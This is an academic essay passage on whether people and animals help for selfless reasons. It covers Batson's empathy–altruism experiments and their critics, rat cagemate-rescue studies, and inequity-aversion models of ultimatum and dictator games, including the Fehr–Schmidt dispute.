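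The social psychologist Daniel Batson has worked on experiments of this kind for some four decades. They test his empathy–altruism hypothesis, that empathy for someone in need produces a terminal desire for that person's welfare (Batson and Shaw 1991, *Evidence for Altruism*). Batson distinguishes empathy, by which he means feelings such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness, from "personal distress", meaning feelings such as alarm and upset. His hypothesis is compatible with people often helping for selfish reasons, and with someone who feels empathy still deciding not to help.

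In many experiments, people who felt more empathy helped more. We can't tell from this whether they are altruists, because empathy may be unpleasant and they may be helping in order to stop feeling it.

### A choice between helping and leaving

In *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981), Batson, Bruce Duncan and colleagues had 44 female psychology students watch another student, "Elaine", do a task while she received electric shocks at random intervals. Elaine was working for the experimenters, and the observers saw a recording that they thought was live closed-circuit television. After the second trial, she said that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to shocks. An assistant then wondered aloud whether the observer might take her place.

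Batson's group had told some observers that if they declined they would have to watch eight more trials, and had told the others that they could leave. To vary empathy, the group showed each observer a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Her answers were very similar to the observer's own in the high-empathy condition and very different in the low-empathy condition. Each of the four groups had 11 observers.

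| Agreed to take the shocks | Low empathy | High empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy escape (free to go) | 2 of 11 (18%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Difficult escape (eight more trials to watch) | 7 of 11 (64%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |

To see why easy escape matters, suppose that taking the shocks would cost an observer *s*, watching the remaining trials would cost her *d*, and still being troubled by Elaine after leaving would cost her *r*. Let *y* be the suffering that Elaine would be spared, and *w* the weight the observer puts on it. She takes Elaine's place when

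*d + w·y > s*, if she would otherwise have to keep watching

*r + w·y > s*, if she is free to go

When escape is difficult, an observer with *w* = 0 may still take the shocks, because she would rather have them than watch eight more trials. So the nine high-empathy observers who helped in that condition could have been selfish. When escape is easy and *r* is close to zero, a selfish observer leaves, but 10 of the 11 high-empathy observers in that condition agreed to take the shocks.

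The low-empathy observers behaved much as selfish people would. Most helped when they would otherwise have had to keep watching, and most left when they could, so the design seems able to detect a selfish motive. The groups were small, but if empathy made no difference under easy escape, a gap as wide as 10 helpers against 2 would arise by chance in only about two of every thousand experiments.

People may favour someone who shares their values for reasons other than empathy, which weakens the design. Batson and his colleagues therefore varied how they produced empathy, which misfortune they used and how they made escape easy. In-Mind's *Altruism* reports more than half a dozen experiments with this logic, in which low-empathy participants consistently helped less when they could easily escape.

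In one experiment, Batson's group told observers that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful". This time even high-empathy observers helped less when they were free to leave. We would expect this if *w* is positive but limited, since a higher *s* can outweigh *w·y*. It also shows that *w* is a free parameter, because if high-empathy observers had refused the milder shocks too, Batson could have said that their concern for Elaine was real but weak.

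The selfish account also has a free parameter, *r*. Batson assumed that leaving would bring relief, but people who feel strong empathy may expect to go on thinking about the victim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* points out that few people would expect to forget their mother's distress just by leaving the room. If *r* is high for exactly those observers who feel empathy, they will take the shocks even when escape is easy and even if they are selfish, so the results in the table no longer favour altruism.

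In 2009 Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this by varying how easily participants expected to stop thinking about the victim. Participants who felt empathy helped more even when they expected this to be easy. That is good evidence against a high *r* for the strangers in these experiments, but not for close family, such as a participant's mother.

### Disapproval, guilt and mood

A selfish helper might want many other things. For each one, Batson and his colleagues looked for a way to separate it from helping, as they had done with relief from watching.

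| What a selfish helper might want | How the experimenters separated it from helping | What high-empathy participants did |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid other people's disapproval | They kept the decision secret | Helped whether or not anyone would know |
| To avoid guilt | They supplied an excuse, such as news that most people asked had refused | Helped despite the excuse |
| To feel less sad | They promised something else that would cheer participants up | Helped anyway |
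| To enjoy the victim's recovery | They said that participants would hear nothing more about the victim | Helped about as readily |

The disapproval experiment, by Jim Fultz, Batson and others in 1986, concerned a lonely first-year student called Janet Arnold. Participants read two notes in which she said she was hoping to make a friend. The experimenters told some to imagine how she felt, and others to stay objective and concentrate on her writing technique. Participants then had an unexpected chance to volunteer to spend time with her. In the secret condition, the notes and replies were in sealed envelopes, and Janet would never learn that anyone had turned her down. In the public condition, both she and the experimenter would know. Participants who had imagined her feelings offered more time than the others in both conditions.

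Another experiment tested whether people want the credit for helping. Participants expected to do a task that would spare someone else electric shocks. Some then learned that the other person would escape the shocks anyway, and some learned that they wouldn't be doing the task after all. Those who felt empathy were in a better mood whenever the other person escaped, whether or not they were responsible, so they weren't just after credit. But an egoist can reply that they wanted the good mood, and that the other person's escape was only a means to it. The test in the last row of the table was needed to address this reply, because people who will never hear how the victim got on can't look forward to good news.

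Some of these results are in doubt. Yamamoto and Hashimoto (2026), in *Empathic Concern and Altruistic Allocation Under Loss Framing*, point out that Fultz's two experiments had only 22 and 32 participants, too few to rule out an effect of secrecy. McCauley and colleagues repeated the work in 2024 with 280 undergraduates and failed to reproduce the original result, finding that neither imagining Janet's feelings nor being observed detectably changed how much people helped. The instruction to imagine her feelings may not have increased empathy, since a 2020 meta-analysis by McAuliffe and colleagues found that telling people to take another's perspective doesn't reliably produce more empathy than telling them nothing.

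The link between empathy and helping has held up better than that instruction. In 2018 McAuliffe and colleagues found clear support for it in a preregistered online study of 680 people (they had published their plan beforehand). But egoists can accept this link more easily than any other part of Batson's case.

Yamamoto and Hashimoto gave 100 Japanese undergraduates 500 yen each to divide with a stranger, and told some of them that the stranger had just lost 400 yen in a lottery. When the stranger would find out how much they gave, participants gave an average of 318 yen to a stranger who had lost money and 192 yen to one who hadn't. When the stranger wouldn't find out, the averages were 210 and 229 yen. The misfortune increased giving only when the recipient would know the amount, which is consistent with giving out of fear of disapproval.

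However, participants reported no more empathy for the unlucky stranger than for the other one, and those whose gifts would be known reported no more concern for their reputation. Yamamoto and Hashimoto suspect that the questionnaire missed feelings participants had. Or hearing about a lost 400 yen may have produced very little empathy, in which case the experiment didn't test Batson's hypothesis. Yamamoto and Hashimoto accept that his experiments used more upsetting situations.

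### Merging with the other person

Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997), in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship*, accepted that Batson's hypothesis had survived most tests against selfish explanations for helping. They proposed a different kind of explanation, that when we feel close to someone or take their perspective, we come to see part of ourselves in that person, so helping them is partly helping ourselves.

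In their first study, 90 students each thought of a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative, and imagined that this person had just been evicted. They chose how much help to offer, from none to letting the person move in rent-free, and rated their empathy and their sense of "oneness" with the person. To measure oneness, the researchers asked them to pick one of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles to represent the relationship, and to say how far they would use "we" to describe it.

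Students offered more help the closer the relationship, and on average both empathy and oneness were greater for friends and relatives than for near strangers. Empathy alone predicted how much help they offered, but it added almost nothing to the prediction once oneness was in the statistical model. Oneness accounted for 30 per cent of the variation in help that no other factor explained, and empathy for less than half of one per cent. Cialdini and his colleagues found the same pattern in two more studies, where the people needing help were a dead friend's orphaned children and someone who needed to make a phone call.

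These students said what they would do but didn't have to do it. They also rated their empathy after choosing how much to help, so their choice may have affected the rating. Batson and colleagues replied the same year with two experiments designed to avoid what they saw as flaws in the method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these experiments clearly showed that empathy played a part in helping.

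Even if oneness makes people help, it is hard to see why this would make them selfish. A student who takes in his evicted brother doesn't think he has been evicted himself. Cialdini and colleagues agree, saying that the merging is conceptual and that nobody feels a sharp pain in his own toe when someone close to him stubs one. The philosopher Joshua May argues that the explanation fails on conceptual grounds for this sort of reason, whatever the experiments show. A helper who literally believed he was also the other person would be deluded, and overlapping circles are no evidence of such a belief.

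Oneness seems to explain what determines *w* in the formula *U = x + w·y*, with people putting more weight on the welfare of those they would call "we". The brother's welfare is still *y*, and the student still gives up some of his own *x* for it. If *w* were zero, the student would have to believe that *y* is really part of *x*, which is a much stranger assumption than that he is fond of his brother. Cialdini and his colleagues call oneness "nonaltruistic" rather than egoistic, because they argue that the distinction between selfish and selfless breaks down when self and other overlap. Their proposal is therefore less of a rival to the other-regarding term than it first appears.

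### When many selfish motives cost more than one altruistic one

Cialdini and colleagues identified a general weakness in Batson's method. Batson tested the selfish motives one at a time and mostly in different situations, so an experiment that removed one motive, such as guilt, may have left another, such as fear of disapproval, in place. Someone committed to the view that all helping is selfish can still argue that whenever Batson removed one selfish motive, another kept people helping.

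Egoism still assumes one fewer motive than altruism, as it does in the philosophers' argument from parsimony, even though it needs half a dozen selfish motives here. Everybody agrees that people dislike guilt, disapproval and sadness, and the altruist also needs these motives to explain the low-empathy observers who left. Under SilasBarta's rule, assumptions common to both sides don't count, which leaves only the altruist's one additional desire.

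The egoist must also assume that in each experiment a second selfish motive was strong enough to keep people helping, and only in people who felt empathy. How much this assumption weakens the case for egoism is easier to see in probabilities than in a count. Suppose five experiments each remove one selfish motive, and that an egoist, before seeing the results, gives an even chance each time that another will be strong enough to keep people helping. The chance that help continues in all five is 1/32, or about 3 per cent. If an altruist expects help to continue 90 per cent of the time, the chance for all five is 59 per cent. The results then favour altruism by about 19 to 1, and someone who started out thinking egoism 19 times as probable as altruism should now be undecided.

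These numbers are invented, but they show how the comparison works. Each success multiplies the odds by 1.8, so discarding Fultz's experiment because of the failed replication lowers the odds from 19 to about 10. The number of selfish explanations it takes to make egoism the less parsimonious view depends on how surprising each substitute motive would have been in advance.

Egoists have a stronger case if they can name a single motive that none of the experiments removed, because they then don't have to propose a new one each time another is ruled out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests fear of divine punishment. An omniscient God would know even what the sealed envelopes hid from other people, and believers may think that God is particularly displeased by those who ignore people they feel sorry for. Nobody has tested this explanation systematically. A study could test it by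 checking whether empathy increases helping as much among people who don't believe in such a God.

Very young children are another possible source of evidence, since they seem less likely to fear God or manage their reputations. The psychologists Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that 18-month-olds will cross a room to pick up a clothes peg that an adult has dropped, even if they have to leave a new toy and get no reward. But the children's parents may have praised them for helping in the past, and these studies controlled for selfish motives much less thoroughly than Batson's.

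Even if experiments ruled out every selfish motive, they wouldn't establish a terminal desire for the other person's welfare. Someone may help because she thinks it is right, as in Sen's cases of commitment, or because she wants to follow a norm of her culture for its own sake. She may also help out of habit, because helping has brought rewards before, without wanting anything from it now. Batson acknowledges that there is little evidence either way on whether people want to uphold moral principles for their own sake. A desire to do one's duty would add a term to the utility function, but a different one from *w·y*.

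### Rats that free a cagemate

When explaining why rats help, we can probably leave out God, guilt and the utilitarian principle. But we can't give rats questionnaires or instructions, so the experiments depend entirely on how we arrange the situation.

*Why help others?* (2023) describes experiments from the 1960s in which rats pressed a bar to help another rat that was hanging in a harness or receiving shocks. The best-known modern experiment is *Empathy and Pro-Social Behavior in Rats* (2011), by Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason. They housed rats in pairs, then shut one of each pair in a narrow tube and left the other free. The free rat could open the tube's door from outside, though nobody had trained it to. Over 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats learned to free their cagemate. Only 5 of 40 learned to open the door when the tube was empty or held a toy rat.

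Ben-Ami Bartal and her colleagues then added a second tube of chocolate chips. The free rats opened both tubes about equally quickly, and often left some chocolate for the cagemate. Finally, the researchers changed the arena so that the trapped rat came out into a separate compartment where the two couldn't meet, and the free rats kept opening the door.

This last test has the same logic as the easy escape in Batson's experiment. If a rat frees its cagemate only for company, it should stop when freeing brings no company. But the rats in the test had already opened the door many times and gained company by doing so, so they may have continued out of habit. In *Desire for social contact, not empathy, may explain "rescue" behavior in rats* (2014), Alan Silberberg and colleagues changed the order, starting with releases that sent the trapped rat into a separate compartment. The free rats opened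 the door much more readily once release led to contact, and the researchers concluded that a desire for contact could explain the original result.

Later experimenters took more care to prevent contact between the rats. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a review mainly about ants, describes a study in which one rat was trapped in a chamber of water and another was free in a dry one. The free rat could pull a chain to let the trapped rat into a third chamber, which the free rat couldn't enter. Rats pulled the chain even though they had no chance of meeting the rat they rescued.

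In another experiment, reported in *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* (2016), rats opened a door to let a soaked companion out of a pool but left the door shut when the pool was dry, even though opening it would still have allowed contact. If they had only wanted company, we would expect them to open it in both cases.

Other results suggest that opening a door doesn't always reveal a desire. In another study in *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, rats that had previously freed cagemates opened empty restrainers just as often and as fast, so some of the original door-opening may have been habit too. But Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate following shaping of the door opening*, trained rats to open the restrainer before any cagemate was inside. The rats then opened it more often and faster for a cagemate than when it was empty. Since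 they all knew how to open the door, this difference is harder to explain as a failure to learn.

Most of this evidence suggests that rats don't free their cagemates only out of a desire for contact, but it doesn't show that they terminally value their cagemates' welfare. A free rat may find a trapped rat's distress unpleasant and open the door to make it stop. Batson designed his experiment to test this explanation. To rule it out in rats, an experimenter would have to let the free rat go somewhere it couldn't see, hear or smell the trapped one, and check whether it stayed to help.

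*Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* reports an experiment with a drug similar to the pill that removes a parent's distress. Rats given midazolam, which reduces anxiety, opened a restrainer to get chocolate but not to free a cagemate. The paper presents this as evidence that negative feelings, rather than a desire for company, move rats to help. But a rat that helps only to relieve its own distress would also stop helping once a drug relieved it. Unlike the parent, these rats couldn't refuse the drug, and it may have removed their concern along with their anxiety.

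### Morgan's canon

People who prefer the social-contact explanation can appeal to Morgan's canon, a rule that the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1894. Under this rule, we should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. For example, if a dog opens a gate after hitting the latch by accident many times, we shouldn't conclude that it understands latches.

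Morgan's canon ranks mental faculties from lower to higher and doesn't count assumptions, though it is often treated as a version of Occam's razor. Morgan denied that simplicity makes an explanation more likely to be true, and he recognised that the simplest explanation might often be that animals think as we do.

The canon doesn't clearly rank all the explanations of the trapped-rat experiments. It counts against the idea that the free rat imagines what the tube is like for its cagemate. But wanting company and being upset by another rat's distress could both be quite basic, and neither is clearly higher than the other. A desire for the cagemate to be out of the tube may not require much imagination either, even if that desire is terminal.

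The canon also applies only if the lower faculty explains the behaviour. Desire for contact plausibly explains the first experiment, in which opening the door always brought a companion. But those who favour this explanation also have to say why, in later experiments, rats rescued others they couldn't meet and ignored a companion in a dry pool. They may find answers, but each will add an assumption. Those who favour empathy also need an extra assumption to explain why some rats opened empty restrainers.

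The primatologist Frans de Waal has pointed out that parsimony can also apply to evolutionary changes. If two related species behave alike in similar circumstances, supposing that they inherited the same mechanism requires fewer changes than supposing that each evolved its own. This can favour attributing the higher mental faculty to animals related to us. The argument is stronger for chimpanzees than for rats, whose last common ancestor with humans lived more than 70 million years ago, although *Animal empathy reconsidered* (2026) cites some reviews reporting that rats and humans use similar brain circuits. The argument also assumes that we know what motivates humans. If Batson is wrong and humans help for selfish reasons, the same reasoning would lead us to expect that rats do too.

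Morgan later added that the canon does not rule out a higher faculty if there is independent evidence that the animal has it. For rats, some of this evidence might come from experiments without tubes. *The social life of Norway rats* (2020), a review, reports that rats spontaneously share food they could have eaten alone, and give it according to the other rat's need. An experimenter would still have to test whether they are responding to the other rat's hunger or just to its begging.

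## Splitting money with a stranger: inequity aversion in bargaining games

When two strangers divide a sum of money, an observer knows both *x* and *y* to the cent, whereas nobody could say exactly how much Elaine's shocks hurt or how much a rat minded being trapped in a tube. Economists have used these bargaining games to estimate how much people care about each other's money, but have disagreed about how useful the estimates are.

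In "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" (1977), George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and much the same in everyone, and should explain differences in behaviour by prices, incomes and other constraints. If a woman listens to more music every year, they would say that practice has made her a better listener, so an hour of music now gives her more enjoyment. The price of enjoying music has in effect fallen, and her tastes haven't changed. They distrusted explanations based on tastes because anyone can invent a taste to suit any behaviour.

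The rule allows for altruism, which Becker included in his models of the family. But it discourages economists from assigning two people different values of *w* to explain why one gives and the other doesn't.

This rule is hard to keep in a laboratory. The experimenter sets the same prices and constraints for everyone in the same role. If people still behave differently, the economist has to explain the difference by what they want, believe or have misunderstood.

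### The ultimatum game and the dictator game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, the two divide the money as proposed, and if she rejects, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, and a proposer who expects this should offer as little as possible.

Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first ultimatum experiment in 1982, with sums of 4 or 10 German marks. According to Falk's *Experimental and behavioral economics*, the average offer was 37 per cent of the money, and 7 of the 21 proposers offered half. When the participants played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32 per cent, and responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers.

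In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, Fehr and Schmidt (1999) reviewed the experiments that followed. Between 60 and 80 per cent of offers were for 40 to 50 per cent of the money, and only about 3 per cent were for less than a fifth. Hardly anyone offered more than half. Responders often rejected low offers, and the lower the offer, the more likely they were to reject it. The pattern persisted in Indonesia when the sum was worth three months' income to the participants. Even Ken Binmore, who has been sceptical of much of this research, accepted the results. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) wrote that experimenters had replicated the results too often for anyone to keep doubting the data.

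A proposer who offers half may be generous, or he may be afraid that the responder will reject less. The dictator game removes the second motive because the other player has to accept whatever division the "dictator" chooses. In a 1994 experiment by Robert Forsythe and colleagues, about 20 per cent of dictators gave nothing, 60 per cent gave something but less than half, and 20 per cent gave half. So fear of rejection can't be the only reason for sharing.

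Rejections are harder for the theories considered so far to explain. A responder who turns down $2 out of $10 gives up $2 to take $8 away from the proposer. Because a rejection leaves both players with less, *U = x + w·y* can't explain it unless *w* is negative.

Some economists kept the self-regarding utility function but dropped the assumption that players choose well. In the learning models of Alvin Roth and Ido Erev, players gradually come to repeat whatever has earned them money. A responder who rejects an offer of 10 per cent loses only that 10 per cent, so she is slow to learn to accept such offers. The proposer loses the other 90 per cent, so he soon learns to offer more. Offers can therefore rise before responders have learned to accept low ones. This might well account for some of the behaviour of people who play many times. It less naturally explains why someone who understands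 a single offer, and sees that rejecting it will cost her money, rejects it in anger.

### A dislike of being behind and of being ahead

Fehr and Schmidt kept the assumption that people choose well and changed what they want. They proposed that some people dislike inequality between themselves and the other players. For two players, the utility function is

*U = x − α × (how far the player is behind) − β × (how far the player is ahead)*

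Only one of the last two terms can apply at a time. *α* measures dislike of being behind, which one might call envy, and *β* measures dislike of being ahead, which is closer to guilt. Fehr and Schmidt assume that nobody minds being ahead more than being behind, so *β* is never larger than *α*. They also keep *β* between 0 and 1. Someone with *β* equal to 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar to reduce his lead by a dollar, which they find very implausible. If both parameters are zero, the person is purely self-interested.

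Suppose the players are dividing one unit of money and the proposer offers a share *s* of less than half. If the responder accepts, she gets *s* and is behind by 1 − 2*s*, so her utility is *s* − *α*(1 − 2*s*). If she rejects, both get nothing and her utility is zero. She therefore rejects whenever

*s < α / (1 + 2α)*

She rejects any offer below a quarter of the money if *α* is one half, below a third if *α* is 1, and below four ninths if *α* is 4. However large *α* is, she never rejects half or more, because such an offer doesn't leave her with less than the other player.

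The calculation is even shorter for a dictator. If he is ahead and gives away one more cent, he loses a cent and his lead shrinks by two cents, so giving is worthwhile only if 2*β* is greater than 1. He therefore shares equally if *β* is above one half and keeps everything if it is below. He would give an amount in between only if *β* were exactly one half, because he would then be indifferent.

Yet 60 per cent of Forsythe's dictators gave something between nothing and half, and Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that this refutes the prediction. They suggest letting the discomfort of being ahead grow faster as the lead grows, so that a dictator gives until the remaining lead no longer bothers him enough to give more. That would fit these gifts, but it would add at least one more free parameter, and they didn't use it in their main analysis.

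When a player is ahead, the new function ranks outcomes exactly as the old one, *x + w·y*, does with *w* equal to *β*/(1 − *β*). When he is behind, *w* is −*α*/(1 + *α*). Someone with *β* at 0.6 and *α* at 1 therefore has a *w* of 1.5 when ahead and −0.5 when behind. A *w* of 1.5 made the hitchhiker want to empty his bank account for Omega, but here it does no harm because *w* changes sign once the two players have equal amounts.

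The change of sign also helps with the prisoner's dilemma. A fixed, positive *w* wrongly implied that people should cooperate with known defectors at least as often as with known cooperators. Inequity aversion predicts a difference in the right direction. In Shafir and Tversky's game, the payoffs are 85, 75, 30 and 25 points, which I treat here as money. Against a known cooperator, an inequity-averse player gets a utility of 75 by cooperating and 85 − 60*β* by defecting, so she cooperates if *β* is above one sixth. Against a known defector, she never cooperates, because doing so would give her fewer points and also put her 60 points behind.

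### One population for several games

Fehr and Schmidt wanted to show that one set of people, with fixed values of *α* and *β*, could behave generously in some games and selfishly in others. They chose the distribution of *α* to match responders' rejections in past ultimatum games, and the distribution of *β* to match proposers' offers.

| Share of people | *α* | Smallest share accepted | | Share of people | *β* |
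|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | Anything | | 30% | 0 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 1/4 | | 30% | 0.25 |
| 30% | 1 | 1/3 | | 40% | 0.6 |
| 10% | 4 | 4/9 | | | |

To see how an offer reveals *β*, imagine a proposer with $36 to divide who knows how common each kind of responder is. An offer of $9 will satisfy 60 per cent of responders, $12 will satisfy 90 per cent, and $16 will satisfy everyone. His expected utility from each offer depends on how much he minds being ahead:

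| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer with *β* = 0 | Proposer with *β* = 0.25 | Proposer with *β* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | 60% | 16.20 | 13.50 | 9.72 |
| $12 | 90% | **21.60** | 18.90 | 15.12 |
| $16 | 100% | 20.00 | **19.00** | 17.60 |
| $18 | 100% | 18.00 | 18.00 | **18.00** |

A completely selfish proposer offers $12, a third of the money, only to improve the chance of acceptance and not out of kindness. The middle type offers $16, although he prefers it to $12 by just ten cents' worth of utility, and the third type offers half. Fehr and Schmidt estimated that about 30 per cent of real proposers offered less than 40 per cent of the money, another 30 per cent offered between 40 and 50 per cent, and 40 per cent offered half.

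Fehr and Schmidt then applied the same population to other games. In one, which Roth and colleagues ran in four countries, nine proposers competed to make an offer to one responder, who could accept only the highest. Within about six rounds the responder was getting the entire sum. Fehr and Schmidt proved that players with any values of *α* and *β* would end up there, so the result doesn't show that they were purely greedy. A proposer can't make the result fair by holding back, because another proposer will win and he will be behind anyway, so he may as well bid more and try to win.

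When one proposer faced several competing responders, 71 per cent of the responders were willing to accept nothing by the final round. The model predicts that everyone will accept nothing if at least one responder has an *α* of zero, because once that responder is going to accept, the others can't prevent an unequal result by refusing. With five responders and 30 per cent of people at zero, the chance that at least one responder has an *α* of zero is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent.

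These are the most persuasive parts of the paper. They show that selfish-looking behaviour in a market is poor evidence of selfish preferences, because caring about fairness makes no difference to what a trader in that position should do. For the same reason, though, we can't learn from these games whether the traders care about fairness. Fehr and Schmidt's function and plain self-interest predict the same behaviour in the game with nine proposers.

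Fehr and Schmidt's population fits Shafir and Tversky's students less well. In that population, 70 per cent of people have a *β* above one sixth, so 70 per cent of the students should have cooperated when they knew the other player had cooperated. Only 16 per cent did, though in other experiments that Fehr and Schmidt cite, where one player moved first and the second responded, second players very often returned cooperation. No choice of *α* and *β* can explain why so many students cooperated only when they didn't know what the other player had done.

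### The quarrel over 0.6

In 2005 Avner Shaked, a game theorist at the University of Bonn, sent several hundred colleagues *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion*, a pamphlet attacking Fehr and Schmidt's work. In it he thanked ten friends for helping him to moderate his "excessively outraged tone". He later wrote a calmer version, *On the Explanatory Value of Inequity Aversion Theory* (Shaked, 2006).

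Much of his case concerned the 0.6 in the table. A proposer who offers half reveals only that their *β* is at least one half. The ultimatum data would look the same if it were 0.51 or 0.95, so the choice of 0.6 needs some other justification.

Shaked traced the value of 0.6 for *β* to the games that Fehr and Schmidt were trying to explain. In one, four players could contribute to a common pool and then pay to punish those who hadn't contributed. Most players contributed everything. Each dollar in the pool returned 40 cents to the person who put it there, so a player who held back a dollar while the others contributed theirs would gain 60 cents and end up a dollar ahead of everyone else. He would contribute the dollar only if his *β* was at least 0.6. The game with competing responders required *β* to be below five sixths, or about 0.83. The lowest value that meets both conditions is 0.6.

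The way Fehr and Schmidt matched each *β* to an *α* had a similar problem. Cooperation in the punishment game lasts only if some players have both a high *β*, so that they contribute, and a high *α*, so that they resent free-riders enough to pay to punish them. The ultimatum data couldn't show whether the same people had both, but Fehr and Schmidt assumed that they did. On that assumption, 40 per cent of people have a *β* of 0.6 and an *α* of at least 1, compared with 16 per cent if the two were unrelated.

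Shaked distinguished explaining data from being compatible with them. If researchers choose a model's parameters without regard to an experiment, and the model then predicts the result, they can claim to have explained it. If they looked at the result before choosing, they have shown only that some parameters fit both this experiment and the earlier ones. He thought Fehr and Schmidt could claim only compatibility for the punishment game, and that they hadn't properly established even that.

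Replying to Shaked, Fehr and Schmidt (2005) conceded the facts about a *β* of 0.6, which they called "just sufficient, but very tight". They defended the value as plausible. Someone with a *β* of 0.6 will give up a dollar if the other player gets at least 67 cents from it. With a *β* of 0.8, 25 cents would be enough, which they considered extreme. They also thought it plausible that people who care a lot about one kind of inequality care a lot about the other. Shaked answered that they should have stated such assumptions before considering the experiments.

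The dispute reached a journal when Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used inequity aversion as a case study in what they thought was wrong with the field. They added the complaint that Fehr and Schmidt had changed the population they assumed. In three later papers on employment contracts, 60 per cent of people were selfish and the other 40 per cent had an *α* of 2 and a *β* of 0.6.

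Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, replied that solving the contract games with four types would have been extremely tedious, and that they had used the same two types in all three papers. They had called their original exercise a crude first test and had never said that the ultimatum data pointed to a unique population. They also cited a result from the contract papers that holds for any mixture of fair and selfish people. An employer can pay a generous wage in advance and trust the worker to make an effort, or can promise a voluntary bonus afterwards. The model implies that the bonus works better, and in the experiment 88 per cent of employers chose it. The model's prediction for average effort was close (5.4, against an observed 5.2), but it underestimated the average bonus (6.2, against an observed 10.4).

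Binmore and Shaked preferred to explain behaviour in the games by social norms. They suggested that people bring various norms into the laboratory, and that the way the experimenter presents the game triggers one of them. On their account, the resulting behaviour persists if nobody can gain by departing from it, and otherwise people drift away from it as they gain experience.

Fehr and Schmidt objected that this explanation could fit any result. In the ultimatum game, suppose that responders will reject any offer below some amount and proposers offer exactly that amount. Then neither side can gain by changing, whether the amount is 5 per cent of the money or 95. An economist who may choose the norm after seeing the result can explain every possible division. Shaked had made much the same complaint about *α* and *β*. I think most readers would agree that Fehr and Schmidt have the stronger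 argument, because their model, with two numbers for each person, still rules out many choices, such as rejecting an offer of more than half.

Eckel and Gintis (2010), in *Blaming the messenger*, defended Fehr and Schmidt by citing other experiments that support the view that people dislike inequality. In a rejoinder, Binmore and Shaked observed that neither reply had challenged any of their factual claims, and added that they considered social preferences and social norms real and too long neglected. By then the two sides agreed that many people care about more than their own money, but disagreed about what it takes to test a particular account of what else they care about.

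Shaked's criticism is strongest against the explanation of the punishment game, which depends on a parameter chosen with that result in mind. It is weak against the explanation of the game with nine proposers, where the parameters don't matter, but self-interest alone predicts that game equally well. The extra terms are useful mainly for explaining rejections, and Fehr and Schmidt had already used the rejections to set *α*.

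### The same people in four games

In 1999, Fehr and Schmidt had proposed a better test, estimating each person's parameters in one game and checking whether they predict what that person does in another. Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann ran this test in a study published in 2011. The same participants played an ultimatum game, a dictator game, a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first, and a game in which players could contribute to a common pool.

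To measure *α*, Blanco and her colleagues used the smallest offer that a participant would accept as a responder. If that offer is a share *s*, the rejection formula gives *α* = *s*/(1 − 2*s*), so someone who accepts nothing below 30 per cent has an *α* of 0.75. To measure *β*, they asked dictators to choose between keeping £20 while the other player got nothing and various equal splits. A dictator who is indifferent between the £20 and a split that gives each player £12 has a *β* of 1 − 12/20, or 0.4. This method gives a specific *β* for people whose *β* an ordinary ultimatum game could only place above one half.

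The model predicted the group's behaviour fairly well but individuals' behaviour less well. A person's choices in one game were often a poor guide to their choices in another. Contrary to Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions, Blanco and her colleagues found no significant correlation between *α* and *β*, and more than a third of the participants had a *β* larger than their *α*.

A model can correctly predict how a group behaves but mispredict individuals if different people behave fairly in different games. Suppose 40 per cent of players share equally in one game and 40 per cent cooperate in another. If they are the same people, a single *β* for each person explains both results. If the two groups barely overlap, each person needs a new *β* for each game, and the model is no longer as simple as it seemed.

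Fehr and Schmidt's general defence is that a model of social behaviour can be useful for predicting averages even if most individuals depart from it, as the theory of competitive prices is. This is reasonable for predicting how a bonus scheme will work, but it doesn't help much in determining whether a particular responder values equality, because a parameter that changes from game to game is unlikely to represent something she wants for its own sake.

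### Whether giving responds to its price

In "Giving According to GARP" (2002), James Andreoni and John Miller tested whether any utility function at all could fit each person's giving, rather than proposing a particular one. GARP, the generalised axiom of revealed preference, is the no-cycle condition that Afriat applied to shoppers' baskets. Here a basket is a pair of amounts, one for the dictator and one for the stranger.

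Their 176 participants divided tokens in a series of dictator games. The number of tokens and their value to each player varied. A token might be worth one point if the dictator kept it and three if he passed it on, which made giving cheap, or the reverse, which made it expensive. This design is closer to what Stigler and Becker had asked for because it shows how people respond when the price of giving changes.

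Suppose a dictator divides 40 tokens between himself and a stranger in each of two games. In the first, a token is worth 1 point to him if he keeps it and 3 points to the stranger if he passes it on. He passes 2 tokens, so he gets 38 points and the stranger gets 6. In the second game, the values are reversed. He passes 38 tokens, so he gets 6 points and the stranger gets 38. He could have achieved either game's result in the other game with tokens left over, so no utility function in which more points are better can produce both choices.

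About 90 per cent of participants never violated the condition, and more than 98 per cent were consistent with it once Andreoni and Miller allowed for very small violations. The games were varied enough to make this a meaningful test, since roughly three quarters of people choosing at random would have violated the condition at least once.

Different people were consistent in different ways. Nearly a quarter kept everything, however much a token was worth to each player. Others equalised the two players' points, and a third group gave tokens to whoever would get more points from them. The *α* and *β* in Fehr and Schmidt's function describe this third group badly, even though its members can pass Andreoni and Miller's test. When a token is worth three points to the stranger and one to the dictator, a dictator in this group gives away all 40 tokens and ends up with nothing, while the stranger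 gets 120 points. Someone who dislikes being behind would stop at 10 tokens, when both have 30 points.

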